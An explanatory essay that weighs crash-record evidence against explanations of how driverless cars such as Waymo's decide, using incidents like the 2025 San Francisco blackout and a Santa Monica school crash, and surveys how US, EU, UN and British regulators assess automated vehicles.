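In July 2026 a federal warning drew attention to driverless cars that interfere with first responders. Crash rates largely leave out this kind of failure too. If a car delays an ambulance by three minutes, the patient may suffer, but the delay isn't counted as a crash.

A human driver who sees a fire engine, a hose across the road and an officer waving usually knows that the normal rules no longer apply, and can work out where to go even if the officer's gesture is vague. A driverless car could fail there because it doesn't recognise the hose, misinterprets the gesture, or follows a cautious rule to stop when unsure.

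Waymo gave a fairly specific explanation of why some of its cars stopped and blocked junctions when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. It said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm, and that so many requests came in at once that the replies were slow. This precaution would have been harmless at one broken light, but it caused obstructions when hundreds failed together.

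### The case for judging by results

The strongest argument for relying on outcomes is that society already judges human drivers by them. A driving examiner watches a learner make a few left turns without asking her to explain how she judges gaps in traffic, and any explanation she gave would probably be wrong. Requiring explanations could also lead to more deaths if it kept a car off the road because its decisions couldn't be explained, even though it was safer than human drivers.

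The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) represents state road-safety offices. Its head, Jonathan Adkins, said in a statement on the IIHS study, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles and not overreact to a single viral video. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* adds that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

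The comparison with licensing is weaker than it looks. An examiner can pass a learner after half an hour because she already knows a lot about people. A learner who stops at red lights and watches for pedestrians almost certainly also knows not to drive off with a person under the car, though no examiner tests this. The Cruise crash showed that we can't assume the same of software, so its good driving in ordinary traffic is weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual situations. A much longer record makes up for some of this, but only for situations common enough to appear in it.

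### When somebody needs a reason

People usually want reasons so that they can approve a car, assign liability or repair a fault, and each purpose calls for a different kind of reason.

A regulator approving a new system has no safety record to go on, and must decide whether the first driverless car may enter a city before it has driven there. Another company can't use Waymo's record as evidence that its own cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or to places where Waymo hasn't operated. To extend a record from Phoenix to a city with snow, someone has to argue that the car relies on things that will still be true there. That argument requires some knowledge of how the system works, though well-chosen tests on snowy roads could replace much of that knowledge.

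Courts and insurers have to deal with individual crashes, and averages are little help with these. A pedestrian who has been hit may still need compensation, even if such accidents are rare. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants data on the causes of crashes and the cost of repairs, as well as crash frequency, before its members price automated miles differently.

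A court could settle many cases without looking inside the network, by asking whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. Waymo made a similar argument in January 2026, after one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. It said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison is useful if the model is right, but it starts when the child becomes visible, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past parked cars outside a school at that hour. The NTSB is investigating the crash.

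A safety record is least able to replace an explanation when an engineer has to fix a fault. A count of crashes or violations can show that something is wrong and, later, whether it has stopped, but not what to change. The engineer can replay the approach to the school bus with the stop sign hidden and see whether the car behaves differently, so she doesn't need a network that explains its decisions in sentences. The school district has neither the recordings nor the software, so it has to rely on the company's account of what went wrong until a regulator investigates.

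### What regulators ask for

As of late 2026, regulators differ mainly in how much they want to know before a car reaches the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment, and NHTSA uses crash reports, investigations and recalls to deal with driving faults once the cars are on the road. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of trivial damage, which should make comparisons easier. Teoh and colleagues want it to also collect mileage by month and place so that researchers can calculate crash rates for every company.

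States can set stricter rules. California requires permits for testing and for carrying passengers. Since July 2026, its police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, which gives officials a record of violations that don't end in a crash.

The UN forum, whose rules many countries outside the United States apply, wants evidence in advance. Its draft rules of January 2026 for automated driving systems in general would require each manufacturer to present a safety case and have its safety management audited. Authorities would also test the car and monitor its performance in use. The European Union has had similar requirements for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and limits how many of each type a manufacturer may sell. The manufacturer must describe how its system works and which hazards it has considered, and must report serious incidents.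 The EU's AI Act mostly leaves the regulation of cars to this vehicle law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the car is responsible for how it drives, and the Act provides for inspectors who can investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

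None of these rules forbids a planner that nobody can interpret. The UN, the EU and Britain want a company to explain why it believes its car is safe, and a company with an opaque planner can answer with tests, driving records and the limits it has placed around the network. It still has to show that the tests cover the situations the car will meet. Many people would have assumed that they covered a stopped school bus, until events in the autumn of 2025 gave reason to doubt it.
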